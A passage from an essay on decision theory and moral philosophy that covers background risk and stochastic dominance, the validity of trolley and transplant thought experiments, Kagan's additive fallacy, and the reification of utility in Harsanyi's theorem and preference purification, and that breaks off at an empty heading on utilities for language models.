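The background risk required is modest. Mu and colleagues consider background risk with a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with fatter tails. A standard deviation of $200 is enough to make accepting an even bet to win $11 or lose $10 dominate refusing it. A bet to win $110 or lose $100 requires about $2,000, and a bet to win $550 or lose $500 requires about $10,000. They estimate that an investor with $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund faces a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year.

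Whether the bet dominates also depends on the shape of the colleague's other risks. If his wealth could never fall below $5,000, refusing the bet would guarantee him at least $5,000, but taking it might leave him with $4,900. The bet therefore couldn't dominate, however uncertain his wealth was above that level. It also couldn't dominate if his wealth followed a bell curve, even though a bell curve has no lowest value. Far below the average, the curve rises so steeply that his wealth is more likely to fall in the $100 range above a target than in the $200 range below it, so taking the bet would make him more likely to miss that target.

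This hardly matters in practice. If the colleague's background risk followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000, Samuelson's bet would improve his chance of reaching every target down to about 4.8 standard deviations below his average. His wealth would end up lower than that less than once in a million times, so he could refuse only if he cared enormously about such remote disasters. Pomatto and colleagues need to add only a little extra risk to the tails. For an even bet to win $12 or lose $10, their background risk is 99 per cent bell curve and has a standard deviation of $3,525. Mu and colleagues show that a large enough bell curve needs no extra tail risk if something like limited liability stops the person's final wealth from falling below some level.

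Fat-tailed background risk can make some simple utility functions unusable. Under one popular function, u(x) = −e^(−ax), a person's wealth doesn't affect whether she accepts a bet, which seems to imply that background risk wouldn't either. But suppose she is cautious enough to refuse a bet in isolation, and her background risk has tails fat enough for the theorem of Mu and colleagues to apply to that bet. Then, as they point out, her expected utility is minus infinity whether she accepts or refuses, so the function can't rank the two options. An economist might fit this function perfectly to her choices between isolated bets and still be unable to use it to advise her once he includes her other risks.

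The background risk must also be independent of the bet. Fire insurance loses buyers money on average, but people sensibly buy it because it pays out when their house has burned down. Similarly, an employee may have good reason to refuse a favourable bet on her employer's shares, since she would tend to lose the bet when she was also likely to lose her job.

### Moral gambles and tiny probabilities

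Tarsney applies the same idea to decisions about other people's lives. In his main example, an option will either save two lives or cause one death, each with probability 1/2, so it has the same odds and ratio of gain to loss as Samuelson's bet. He assumes that the person choosing cares at least partly about the total amount of value in the world. She has background uncertainty about that total because she doesn't know how much value there will be apart from the effects of her choice.

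Tarsney proposes that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no other option stochastically dominates it. This rule seems far too permissive when applied to a gamble in isolation, because it lets someone prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving ten lives to a 50 per cent chance of saving a thousand. But if she is also uncertain about the value of the rest of the world, the chance of saving a thousand can dominate, in which case she must choose it. This happens, for example, if her uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution with a 95 per cent probability that the value is within 500 lives of its average.

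To find out how strict the rule becomes, Tarsney keeps the 1/2 chance of causing one death and varies the chance of saving two lives. The gamble saves lives on average if this chance is above 0.25, and with the same background uncertainty, it dominates doing nothing if the chance is above about 0.2523. For ordinary gambles like this one, the rule is nearly as strict as maximising the average number of lives saved.

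Dominance is much less strict about small chances of enormous benefits. If the gamble might save 2,000 lives instead of two, it saves lives on average when the chance of success is above 0.00025, but it dominates doing nothing only when the chance is above about 0.0030, twelve times as high. Saving 2,000 lives can bring the total up to a given target from as much as 2,000 lives below it. But if the target is far below average, the total is very unlikely to be more than a few hundred lives short of it, so most of the extra lives saved make no difference to whether the total reaches the target. With a distribution that has the same 95 per cent range but much fatter tails, the required chance rises to about 0.0095.

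If a gamble's chance of success is small enough, no prize can make it dominate a sure thing. Suppose the choice is between saving one life for certain and a long shot that succeeds with probability p. If the possible values of the rest of the world are spread over a range of about a billion lives, the certain option raises the chance of reaching a target near the middle by roughly one in a billion. The long shot can't raise the chance of reaching any target by more than p. If p is well below one in a billion, the long shot can't dominate, even if success would create 10^52 future lives. Tarsney thinks a billion is a conservative figure for the spread, so the true threshold may be much lower.

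Background uncertainty also doesn't help with a gamble that would either double the value of the world or destroy it, because the gamble's stakes are as large as the world's total value and depend on it.

Tarsney's argument requires the background uncertainty to have fat tails. He argues that it does because nobody knows how many galaxies lie beyond those we can observe, or how many beings live in them. Even someone who favours a distribution with thin tails should give some weight to fatter ones, and far enough from the average, the fattest tail accounts for most of the probability in the mixture. He admits that the universe may well be infinite, and that it is unclear how to extend his argument to that case.

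It is also strange that the number of distant galaxies should affect whether we ought to risk one life to save two. The number is relevant if what matters is total value, because it affects how likely each total is. But someone who cares about the difference she makes, rather than the total, can ignore the galaxies. Her gamble is then isolated again, and Tarsney's rule lets her refuse it.

*Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* may offer another defense of choosing the option with the highest expected value. Zhao says we should think about each moral decision as part of a larger series, and argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer that we choose this way consistently. The argument doesn't depend on distant galaxies, but it does require the series to guide what we do on a single occasion.

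### Do people combine their risks?

Many people refuse small favourable bets, which they would rarely do if they took their background risk into account. Mu and colleagues cite a study by Barberis, Huang and Thaler (2006) of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth was over $10 million. Of those offered a hypothetical bet with even chances of winning $550 or losing $500, 71 per cent refused. Background risk with a standard deviation of about $10,000, only 0.1 per cent of $10 million, can be enough to make this bet dominant.

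Mu and colleagues conclude that, at plausible levels of background risk, no theory can assume all at once that people are averse to small risks, respect stochastic dominance, and take background risk into account. Aversion to small risks is commonly observed, and few economists want to give up stochastic dominance, so Mu and colleagues suggest giving up the third assumption. They say that people engage in narrow framing, judging each risk separately from the others. Their challenge is stronger than Rabin's in one respect, because it doesn't assume expected utility theory or rely on anyone's answers about enormous bets.

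The clients may also have refused for other reasons, such as hating to lose a bet, apart from the money lost. Someone who feels this way can refuse without choosing a dominated option, because an option that is dominated in money may not be dominated once everything she cares about is counted. But as with regret in the Allais gambles, the feeling would have to be quite strong to make a millionaire give up an average gain of $25 to avoid an even chance of losing $500.

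If narrow framing is as common as the bank study suggests, maximising average money is a poor description of how people treat small bets, even in ordinary life. It is much better as advice, because a person who cares only about her final wealth and has plenty of independent background risk should take Samuelson's bet, even if she would refuse it were the rest of her wealth fixed. Her refusal in that isolated case is evidence about her preferences, but it gives her no reason to refuse the bet when she also faces her other risks.

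## What can a moral case show once everything but one principle has been removed?

Philosophers separate some moral choices from the rest of life, as they do with gambles. In a famous case called Transplant, a surgeon has five patients who will die unless each receives a new organ. A healthy man who matches all five comes in for a check-up. The surgeon could kill him and save the five by transplanting his heart, lungs and kidneys. Readers have little to consider except whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five, and most judge that it isn't.

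Philosophers often use this verdict against utilitarianism, which in its simplest form holds that we should always do whatever produces the most pleasure minus pain. This can go wrong if readers react to something other than what the author stipulated, or if they judge the case correctly but apply the verdict where it doesn't hold. In 2016 the philosopher James Wilson described these as problems of internal and external validity, terms that social scientists use for experiments. Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, explains the terms with an experiment in which people read a candidate's election address next to a photograph, and the experimenter varies the candidate's hair colour. If nothing else differs, the experiment can show that hair colour affected people's answers, but the result may not apply to real elections, where voters know much more about the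 candidates.

### Trolleys and transplants

Philosophers designed Transplant and related cases to be compared with one another. In 1967 Philippa Foot described a judge who can prevent a bloody riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. She compared him with the driver of a runaway tram, who can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. Each could kill one person to save several. Foot assumed that the driver may steer towards the one man but that the judge may not frame anyone. She explained the difference mainly by arguing that avoiding injury to people matters more than bringing them aid. The driver will kill someone on either track, so he should kill as few as possible. The judge kills nobody if he does nothing, although he fails to help the rioters' victims.

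Judith Jarvis Thomson tested this explanation by changing the cases. She replaced the driver with a bystander who can divert the trolley by throwing a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five people die but doesn't kill them, so Foot's distinction suggests that he should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought he was allowed to throw it, though she later changed her mind. She also imagined that the surgeon in Transplant had caused his patients' organ failure himself.

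| Agent | What happens if he does nothing | May he kill the one? |
|---|---|---|
| Tram driver | He kills five | Yes |
| Bystander at the switch | He lets five die | Yes |
| Surgeon | He lets five die | No |
| Surgeon who caused the illnesses | He will have killed five | No |

The verdicts don't depend on whether the agent would otherwise kill five people or let them die, so Foot's distinction can't explain them.

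Comparisons like this don't require everyone to agree about each case. Dowding cites experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene in which about four-fifths of people supported throwing the switch to save the five, but less than a third supported saving them in the cases Greene compared it with. We can still ask what explains such a large drop. But a comparison cancels out a distortion only if the distortion affects both cases equally.

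### Do readers accept the stipulations?

In Thomson's footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. *Revisiting External Validity* (Bauman, McGraw and colleagues, 2014) reports that students often scoff at the idea that anyone's body could stop a train.

Suppose a reader is sure that pushing the man would kill him, but privately thinks there is only a one in ten chance that he would stop the trolley. She would then expect 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 deaths on average if she pushes him, compared with five if she does nothing. If she has no doubts about the switch, she would expect throwing it to lead to one death instead of five. She would approve of the switch and disapprove of the push even if she cared only about the number of deaths. In that case, a philosopher who attributed her different answers to a moral distinction between pushing the man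 and throwing the switch would be wrong.

Some readers doubt the scenarios they are given. In two studies from 2009, Greene and his colleagues let participants tick a box to say they couldn't take the description seriously. About 5 per cent did so in one study and 12 per cent in the other, and the researchers removed their answers. They also asked participants how likely the action was to have the stipulated result. Bauman and colleagues point out that disbelief still affected the remaining participants' choices.

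*Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Arseny Ryazanov and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 participants. Participants who were explicitly told what an action would lead to still substituted their own estimates of what was likely, and these estimates influenced their moral judgements. This is a serious problem for anyone who draws fine distinctions from pairs of cases, because the change meant to isolate a moral principle may also change how likely the outcome seems.

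Bauman and colleagues complain more broadly that trolley cases lack three kinds of realism: people don't take them seriously, the events don't resemble everyday life, and the cases may not engage the mental processes people use for other moral problems. In one study, 84 students each read one of two cases. Of those who read the footbridge case, 63 per cent found at least a little humour in it, compared with 33 per cent of those who read the switch case. In a separate online survey, 223 people rated the realism of several scenarios on a seven-point scale. The footbridge averaged 3.5 and the switch 3.9. An older case, in which a man considers stealing an overpriced drug to save his wife, averaged 4.8, and short descriptions of decisions about abortion and gay marriage averaged more than 6.

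These ratings matter more for comparing the two cases, because the footbridge is both funnier and less believable than the switch. They don't show that anyone's verdict was wrong. A person can laugh at the footbridge and still be right that pushing the man is wrong, and can have an opinion about a runaway trolley without having seen one.

The evidence about mental processes is weaker. People normally feel uncomfortable around those who reject their strong moral convictions. In a survey of 48 people, Bauman and colleagues found this pattern for trolley cases only among participants who considered the cases relatively realistic. The sample was small, the result for the switch case was barely statistically significant, and the measure of realism included questions about whether the scenario was funny. Even if the result holds up, it is mainly a warning to psychologists who want a general theory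 of moral judgement, and psychology is the field Bauman and colleagues criticise. They would keep moral dilemmas but use more believable ones, such as a hospital allocating scarce treatment or a manager deciding whom to lay off.

People may also choose differently when something real depends on the choice. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn and colleagues told participants that five mice were about to receive a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know that. Of those facing the apparently real choice, 84 per cent pressed the button, compared with 66 per cent of those who only imagined it. Participants' answers to ordinary written dilemmas didn't predict whether they would press the button.

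This makes trolley cases a poor guide to behaviour. It is less damaging to moral philosophy, because what someone does under pressure is not the same as what she thinks is permissible. A person might believe that she should press the button and still refuse because she can't bear to do it.

### Readers who imagine the wrong case

Rosenqvist (2020), in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, argues that doubts about a case's stipulations can explain some of the hostility to utilitarianism. In his version of Transplant, he stipulates that killing the patient would maximise pleasure minus pain. Readers may accept this and still imagine a situation in which it is false, which he calls misimagining the case.

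He illustrates the idea with a story by Brian Weatherson. Two people stand arguing in the fast lane of a motorway and hold up the traffic. A driver shoots them, and the narrator adds that he did the right thing, because they should have argued somewhere else. Most of us imagine a murder. We could make the narrator's comment true by supposing that the argument was about to set off a bomb and kill a million people, but nothing in the story prompts us to do so.

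Rosenqvist suggests that we automatically fill in a story with whatever seems natural, and that these additions can override what the author explicitly tells us. In Transplant, a reader may naturally assume that someone will find out, that frightened people will avoid hospitals, and that some of the new organs will fail. Killing one person to save five is a net gain of four lives, so four deaths among people too frightened to see a doctor would cancel it out. A reader who imagines more than four such deaths and condemns the surgeon believes she has found a counterexample to utilitarianism, but a utilitarian would also condemn the surgeon in the situation she imagines.

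To prevent this, Rosenqvist rewrites the case. In one version, civilisation has collapsed and the surgeon runs an isolated hospital in a desert that will soon be impassable. The six patients are the last she will ever have, her robots can perform any transplant without risk, and she can escort the survivors to safety. In a more extreme version, she and her patients are on a small platform in an otherwise empty universe that will end in ten minutes. If she operates, five people will wake and enjoy nine pleasant minutes. If she doesn't, only one will.

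Rosenqvist weakly judges that the surgeon should kill the patient in the desert case, and he thinks she should operate in the platform case too. He admits that his utilitarian beliefs may have corrupted his intuitions, but he expects even opponents of utilitarianism to condemn these killings less strongly than the original one. That would be enough to weaken the objection.

He gives no survey evidence for this, and a weaker reaction would have more than one explanation. The patient in the original case loses perhaps forty years of life, while the patient on the platform loses nine minutes. Someone who thinks killing is wrong largely because of what it takes from the victim might object less to the second killing even if she had imagined both cases perfectly. Rosenqvist replies that readers also add morally relevant details to the short version, as he does when he pictures the surgeon in a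 gloomy cellar, scalpel in hand. That is a fair point, but it means neither version isolates the number of people saved.

A better test would keep the original case and ask readers what they thought would happen, as Greene did with the trolleys. If readers who fully believe in the benefits still condemn the surgeon, their verdict can't be due to imagining the case wrongly. Until someone does this for Transplant, Rosenqvist gives us a reason to trust the verdict somewhat less, but not to dismiss it.

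Removing all the distracting details wouldn't help. Suppose an author told us only that a person can maximise pleasure minus pain by committing an act of violence, and asked whether she should. Rosenqvist expects that we would have no intuition against utilitarianism, because the description is too abstract. We need concrete details such as surgeons and organs to react to, but these also bring in our beliefs about hospitals. An author therefore can't remove everything except one principle and still expect us to have an intuition about what is left.

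### What makes a case a good one?

*Fanciful Examples* (Stoner and Swartwood 2017) argues that many critics misunderstand what invented cases are for. It defends using them within reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together. A case leads a reader to a judgement that conflicts with something she believes, so she has to give up one or the other. A student who has never heard of utilitarianism might believe that morality requires us to save as many lives as possible. Transplant can show her that she doesn't accept this without exceptions.

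The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that our reactions to fanciful cases are data about the wrong thing, so studying them to learn about morality is like pointing an electron microscope at cartoons of insects. Stoner and Swartwood reply that a case is a way to expose a conflict among the reader's own beliefs, not an instrument for observing the outside world. They propose three conditions for a good case.

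- Most of the intended readers can form a definite belief about it. A case of Derek Parfit's probably fails here. You and your child are in a collapsing building. You can save the child by using a stranger as a shield, which will cost her a leg, and save yourself at the cost of her other leg. You think that only a child's life could justify such an injury, so you save the child and let yourself die. Stoner and Swartwood find themselves unable to say whether this is wrong.
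- Readers still trust that belief after thinking about it. Parfit also describes a man who never cares about pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He seems obviously irrational, until we try to imagine being him. Every Tuesday he minds the pain and would want to rebel against the plans he made on other days. He may be less like an irrational person than like someone who is callous towards a stranger.
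- The belief really does conflict with the one that the author wants to challenge.

None of these conditions requires realism, and simple fantasies can be much easier to judge than real life. In one of Stoner and Swartwood's examples, an enormous seven-footed alien with a snout lands on Earth and politely asks the way to the library. It would clearly be wrong to kill and eat it to find out how it tastes, so human DNA can't be the only thing that gives a creature moral standing.

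These conditions seem right, but readers can't always tell whether a case meets them. Someone who misimagines Transplant has a definite belief about it and may still trust that belief after careful thought. The case fails the third condition for her because the version she imagined doesn't conflict with utilitarianism, but she can't notice this unless she realises what she has added.

Jonathan Dancy objects that imaginary cases are underdescribed. Dowding thinks this problem is worse for fantastic ones. In one of Thomson's cases about abortion, seeds drift through the air and grow into people if they take root in your carpet. Readers might reasonably want to know whether these are ordinary people or plants that resemble them. Dowding concludes that the more fantastic the story, the less we can trust our reactions to it, and he cites the philosopher Jakob Elster in support.

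This seems too strong as a general rule. Rosenqvist discusses a case from Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen in which people are born with two hundred arms and legs and can control only 1 per cent of their bodies at a time. Removing the other 99 per cent gives them more control over their lives. The case is far stranger than Transplant, but we easily accept its central stipulation because the rest of the description makes it plausible. The stipulations need to fit together, and making a case less realistic can sometimes help with that.

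Missing details are harmless if they wouldn't change the verdict. *In Defense of the Trolley Method* (Stoner and Swartwood, 2025) makes this point with a parody of Transplant in which the surgeon is Sara, a divorced mother of two with large student loans and a difficult relationship with her parents. None of this affects whether she may kill a healthy man for his organs. Stoner and Swartwood are replying to Guy Crain, who objected that readers fill in anonymous characters with details from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They argue that even if readers do this, the case they imagine is still one in which they think it wrong to kill one person to save five.

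But Stoner and Swartwood have also seen students add details from their own cultures to each other's cases, which reversed the intended verdict. They count those cases as badly underdescribed. So Dancy's objection may still apply, but it has to be checked for each case. In Transplant, the surgeon's biography makes no difference to the verdict, but the effect on other people who need a hospital might.

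### The additive fallacy

Suppose that readers judge a case exactly as its author intended. They can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

In 1975 James Rachels described two men who each stand to inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in his bath. Jones goes in intending to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. The two men seem equally bad. Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, and used this to argue against the American Medical Association's view that doctors may sometimes let a patient die but may never kill one.

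Shelly Kagan replied in 1988 that this reasoning assumes that if a factor "makes a difference anywhere, it makes a difference everywhere". He called the mistake the additive fallacy, because it treats each factor as adding a fixed amount to the moral total. As Stoner and Swartwood explain, other pairs of cases give the opposite result. In the first case of one of Kagan's pairs, Ludwig sees Sylvia drowning but doesn't rescue her, because the rocks would badly damage his boat. In the second, his boat is about to hit Sylvia, and he doesn't steer away, for the same reason. Most people think running her over is worse.

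A made-up formula shows how both pairs of verdicts could be correct. Let c be the sacrifice the man would have to make to keep the victim alive, and let d be 1 if he lets the victim die and 0 if he kills. Suppose this sacrifice is a partial excuse for failing to rescue someone but no excuse for killing, so that the wrongness of the act is 10 − c × d. For Smith and Jones, c is 0, because saving the boy would have required no sacrifice that counts as an excuse. In Ludwig's case, the damage to his boat makes c equal to 4.

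| Act | c | d | Wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith drowns the boy | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Jones lets the boy drown | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Ludwig runs Sylvia over | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Ludwig lets Sylvia drown | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Because c and d multiply, changing d makes no difference when c is 0. Anyone who looked only at Smith and Jones would conclude that the distinction between killing and letting die is irrelevant, although it matters a good deal to how we should judge Ludwig. The difference isn't constant in the boat cases either. If the rocks would only scratch the paint, so that c is 1, it shrinks from 4 to 1. Health and wealth interacted in the same way, since the value of being healthy depended on whether the person was rich.

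Rachels made his cases alike in every other respect to isolate the distinction he was testing. This is good experimental practice, but it also removed the other factor. His cases do refute the view that killing is always worse than letting die. But supporters of the medical association need only believe that it is worse when doctors treat terminally ill patients, and cases about two men who want to murder a child provide very little evidence about that.

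People can make the same mistake with the trolley cases. The bystander at the switch is permitted to kill one person to save five, but it doesn't follow that five lives always outweigh one. Thomson used Transplant to challenge readers who had drawn that conclusion, but Transplant doesn't show that saving more people can never justify killing.

Kagan's point also limits what Thomson's comparisons can show about Foot's view. Whether the agent would otherwise kill five people or let them die makes no difference to the verdicts in Thomson's four cases, but it could still matter in others. Foot later gave an example in which a rescuer is driving to save five people from drowning. The rescuer may drive past a man who needs her help to survive, but she may not run over a man who is trapped on the road. In this example, the distinction between killing and letting die seems to matter a great deal.

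This is probably the strongest criticism of simplified moral cases, and Stoner and Swartwood accept it. It rules out one common way of generalising from a case, but it doesn't undermine the verdict about the case itself.

### From the case to practice

How far a verdict must generalise depends on what the author is trying to prove, so Dowding asks critics to say exactly what is wrong with a particular use of a case. He distinguishes cases that merely illustrate a claim from those that serve as analogies, work by comparison with each other, test a general theory, or represent the structure of a problem.

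In another of Thomson's cases, you wake up to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected a famous violinist to your kidneys. He will die if you disconnect him within nine months. Thomson uses this case to challenge the claim that if a fetus has a right to life, abortion must be wrong. To refute that claim, she needs only one situation in which a right to life doesn't include a right to use someone else's body. Her argument therefore holds even though few pregnancies begin with a kidnapping, but that difference would matter if someone claimed that the case justifies every abortion.

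Peter Singer's drowning child case has to generalise much further. If you can save a child from a shallow pond at the cost of muddy clothes, you clearly should, and Singer argues that people in rich countries have a similar duty to the world's poor. Dowding replies that if you found a child drowning in the pond every day, it might be better to persuade others to help you build a fence, which might support working for structural change instead of giving aid directly. The case alone doesn't establish Singer's conclusion, and most of his article is about whether several differences between the pond and global poverty matter.

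People make serious mistakes when they skip that work. In ticking-bomb cases, torturing a prisoner is certain to produce information that will save thousands of lives. Henry Shue objects that such cases add good features that reality lacks (idealisation) and leave out bad features that it has (abstraction). Real interrogators rarely know that they have the right person or that torture will work. Richard Yetter Chappell similarly warns about carrying tidy stipulations into practice.

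Stoner and Swartwood agree. They say a ticking-bomb case can refute the belief that torture is wrong in every possible situation, but can't show that any government should practise it. Shue once wrote that "artificial cases make bad ethics", but later narrowed this to a warning against basing institutional preparations on imaginary cases, which Stoner and Swartwood think is exactly right. Rosenqvist's case of the surgeon in the desert is limited in the same way. Even if she should kill her patient, it doesn't follow that a surgeon in an ordinary hospital should, because the killing could frighten other patients and the surgeon can't be certain that the operations will succeed.

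Crain objects more generally that real decisions are usually uncertain, depend on past experience and rarely come with a list of options. Stoner and Swartwood reply that invented cases aren't meant to model real decisions. They compare the cases to clinical trials, which don't resemble a conversation between a doctor and a patient but do improve the beliefs the doctor brings to it.

This answers Crain's objection as they report it, but the comparison with drug trials also raises a problem for them. Doctors have to ask whether the patients in a trial were similar enough to their own, since a drug that helped otherwise healthy adults may harm someone who takes five other medicines. Someone who has tested a moral belief only in invented cases likewise has to ask whether those cases are similar enough to the real ones.

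Stoner and Swartwood also argue that extreme cases can clarify ordinary ones, as in the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors. You pick a door, the host opens another that he knows is empty, and you may switch to the remaining one. You should switch, though many people think it makes no difference. This would be obvious if there were a hundred doors and the host opened 98 empty ones. With n doors, switching wins with probability (n − 1)/n, which is 99 per cent for a hundred doors and about 67 per cent for three. The extreme case is a reliable guide because we can prove that the same formula covers both.

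Stoner and Swartwood then apply the idea to a case by Peter Unger. Bob has put his retirement savings into an expensive car. He can save a child from a train only by diverting it towards the car, and he lets the child die. Nearly everyone thinks this is monstrous, so we can't consistently believe that morality never requires large sacrifices for strangers. But there is no formula for getting from Bob's case to that of someone planning her monthly budget. Bob is the only person who can save this child, and he has to do it only once, while a donor is one of millions of people who could help and will face the same choice again next month. Stoner and Swartwood claim only that the case makes it easier to see that the budget is a serious moral question. That seems right, but we can't use the case to work out how much she should give.

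Dowding describes a similar difference between stories and scientific models. The principle of the lever assumes a rigid beam and no friction. No real lever meets these assumptions, but an engineer can calculate the error they cause and correct for it. We don't know how to correct Transplant in the same way by adding frightened patients and failed operations back in.

Dowding thinks some invented cases do generalise in this way, because their structure can be stated mathematically. In an example from David Estlund, a patient will die unless one doctor operates and another sews her up afterwards. If both do their part, the result is much better than if neither does. If only one does, the patient suffers or dies sooner for nothing, which is worse than if both stay away. So neither doctor is obliged to act if the other won't, and the same reasoning applies to any case where the outcomes are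 ranked this way, medical or not. But the structure alone doesn't settle who is to blame if the patient dies. In a real hospital, the administrators might be to blame for failing to make sure that both doctors were there.

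## When is a simplified concept mistaken for the thing it simplifies?

Someone who applies the verdict on Transplant to a real hospital has forgotten what the case left out. People can make the same mistake with a theory. A utility function starts as a summary of a person's choices, but economists and philosophers may come to treat it as a quantity inside her and draw conclusions about her from features that only the summary has.

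Philosophers use the term reification for treating an abstraction made for some purpose as a thing that exists independently of that purpose. Alfred North Whitehead called this mistake the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness" in *Science and the Modern World* (1925). His main example was the idea that each bit of matter has a definite location at each instant. He thought physicists could usefully calculate with this idea, but that nature doesn't really consist of such bits.

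An abstraction can be useful without being exact. The traveller's tipping point for Bangkok may vary a little from day to day, but an economist can still use 0.75 to predict most of her choices. He would be mistaking the number for her preferences if he concluded that she really prefers a 77 per cent chance of Cardiff to Bangkok, and that she errs on the days when she refuses it. There may be nothing in her preferences that corresponds to the difference between 0.75 and 0.77 on his scale.

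### Utility and well-being

People easily mistake utilities for amounts of well-being. Harsanyi used the axioms of expected utility to argue for utilitarianism. He proved that society's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities if everyone's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms, society's preferences do too, and society is indifferent whenever all its members are. Utilitarians also rank policies by a sum, but they add up well-being. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, reports that Sen and the economist John Weymark objected to Harsanyi's argument. They argued that he may have shown that overall good is a sum of people's utilities, but he did nothing to connect those utilities with how well off people are.

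Suppose we can measure Clara's and Tom's well-being on a scale from 0 to 100. Both dislike risk and choose the gamble with the highest average square root of well-being. For example, each is indifferent between 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100, because the square root of 25 is 5, and the square roots of 0 and 100 also average 5. Their utilities are therefore the square roots of their well-being. For each person, utility and well-being rank guaranteed outcomes in the same order, but the policy with the higher total utility may have the lower total well-being.

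| Policy | Clara's well-being | Tom's well-being | Total well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Equal | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

A utilitarian should choose the unequal policy. Someone who adds up utilities should choose the equal one, and Harsanyi's theorem is about that total.

Clara's choices can't show that her utility is her well-being, because they also depend on how she feels about risk. Thoma (2026) points out in *The precision fallacy* that a person can want every extra euro as much as the last and still take the more cautious option in both of Allais's choices, without violating the axioms. This person's utility function for money is then curved, even though she wants each euro equally. We could also describe Clara's choices without her utilities, less neatly but just as accurately, by saying that she values a gamble at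 the square of the average square root of its outcomes. An even chance of 0 or 100 is then worth 25, which matches the sure outcome she likes equally well.

Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, explains that his and Sen's objection to Harsanyi relies on the claim that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is ordinal, while Harsanyi's conclusion requires more than an ordering. He concedes that John Broome and Mathias Risse have identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen ignored, but he doesn't think their proposal gives Harsanyi the justification he needs.

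Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, by arguing that words like "well-being" don't, or didn't, determine exactly which quantity they refer to. The example of Clara and Tom assumes that well-being is already a precise quantity, which utility might fail to measure. If Greaves is right, Harsanyi has given a vague word a precise meaning rather than confused two quantities. The critics may be the ones reifying an abstraction, because they assume there is a true amount of well-being for him to get wrong.

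Whether this works depends on whether we have another way to compare improvements. On the well-being scale, Clara gains less by going from 0 to 36 than by going from 36 to 100, but in utility she gains more, 6 compared with 4. If her gambles are the only way to find out which improvement is bigger, we may as well use them. But someone who thinks well-being is pleasure minus pain might be able to compare the improvements directly, for example by counting hours of equally intense pleasure. Another drawback of Harsanyi's definition is that if Clara became less cautious and nothing else about her life changed, her utilities would change, so we would have to say that some improvements were now worth more to her compared with others.

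### Looking for someone's true preferences

Economists often judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, which is difficult when those preferences are inconsistent. A common response is to treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and work out what each person would have preferred if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this implicitly models a person as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in an outer psychological shell that distorts them.

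Thoma gives an example of a tenant choosing between three flats.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | small | medium | close |
| D | medium | short | far |
| E | large | long | medium distance |

The tenant finds it hard to weigh these features against each other, so she prefers whichever flat has more advantages. She prefers D to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D because it is larger and closer to nature. But she also prefers C to E because it is closer to nature and has a shorter commute.

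An economist can make her preferences consistent by reversing any one of the three. Reversing the first puts C on top, reversing the second puts D on top, and reversing the third puts E on top. In the view that Infante and colleagues criticise, she already has one of these rankings and acts against it when she chooses in a circle. That might be true of someone who knows she wants a garden and keeps forgetting it, but it seems unlikely to be true of everyone who has trouble choosing a flat.

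Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that we can explain purification without an inner agent by using structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. A person's purified preferences are then the ones she ought to have. Thoma agrees that this view is more plausible, and grants for the sake of argument that rational people must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. But she argues that purification still fails for people whose attitudes are vague or unsettled. The axioms require the tenant to adopt a consistent ranking but don't determine which one, and her existing desires may not determine it either. Thoma uses the term "precision fallacy" for the inference that because someone ought to have precise preferences, we can measure her welfare precisely before she has formed them.

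A single vague desire can cause the same problem. Suppose the tenant wants a tasteful flat and doesn't care how tasteful it is. We show her a long row of flats that are otherwise equally good, starting with a tacky one and ending with a tasteful one. Each differs from the next by something tiny, such as one ornate door handle. She is indifferent between any two neighbouring flats but prefers the last flat to the first. To be consistent, she would have to prefer some flat to the one before it, but she can't work out which one from her desire for a tasteful flat.

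Calling the tenant indifferent whenever she can't decide may not avoid this. Suppose we call her indifferent between C and D, and D's building also has larger flats, the largest of which is clearly better than C. Expected utility theory then requires an exact size at which a flat in that building becomes better than C. Thoma thinks the tenant's desires might not settle the matter for a whole range of sizes. Thoma suggests that the same is often true of people who make the common choices in the Allais gambles. They could become consistent by being either more or less cautious, and there may be no psychological fact about which would reflect their real attitude to risk.

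An economist who wants a single ranking has to fill these gaps, and may do so with his own values. Thoma notes that discussions of nudging, such as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's, tend to assume that consumers really prefer the healthier of two foods. Some more formal methods of correcting choices assume that people would ideally be neutral about risk. The economist may also intervene where there is nothing to correct. If a tenant changes her mind every day about two flats and loses nothing by it, she isn't acting against her own interests, even if she is being irrational.

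Thoma recommends either accepting that some questions about welfare have no precise answer, or admitting that the measure of welfare isn't based only on what people want. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have developed a method that takes the first approach. It ranks one option above another when a person consistently chooses it in different contexts, and can leave the two unranked when her choices vary and she hasn't made a clear mistake. This seems better than purification for the tenant. Purification may still be appropriate when people choose inconsistently because they have false beliefs, since they may then have a definite preference to recover.

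### Utilities for language models

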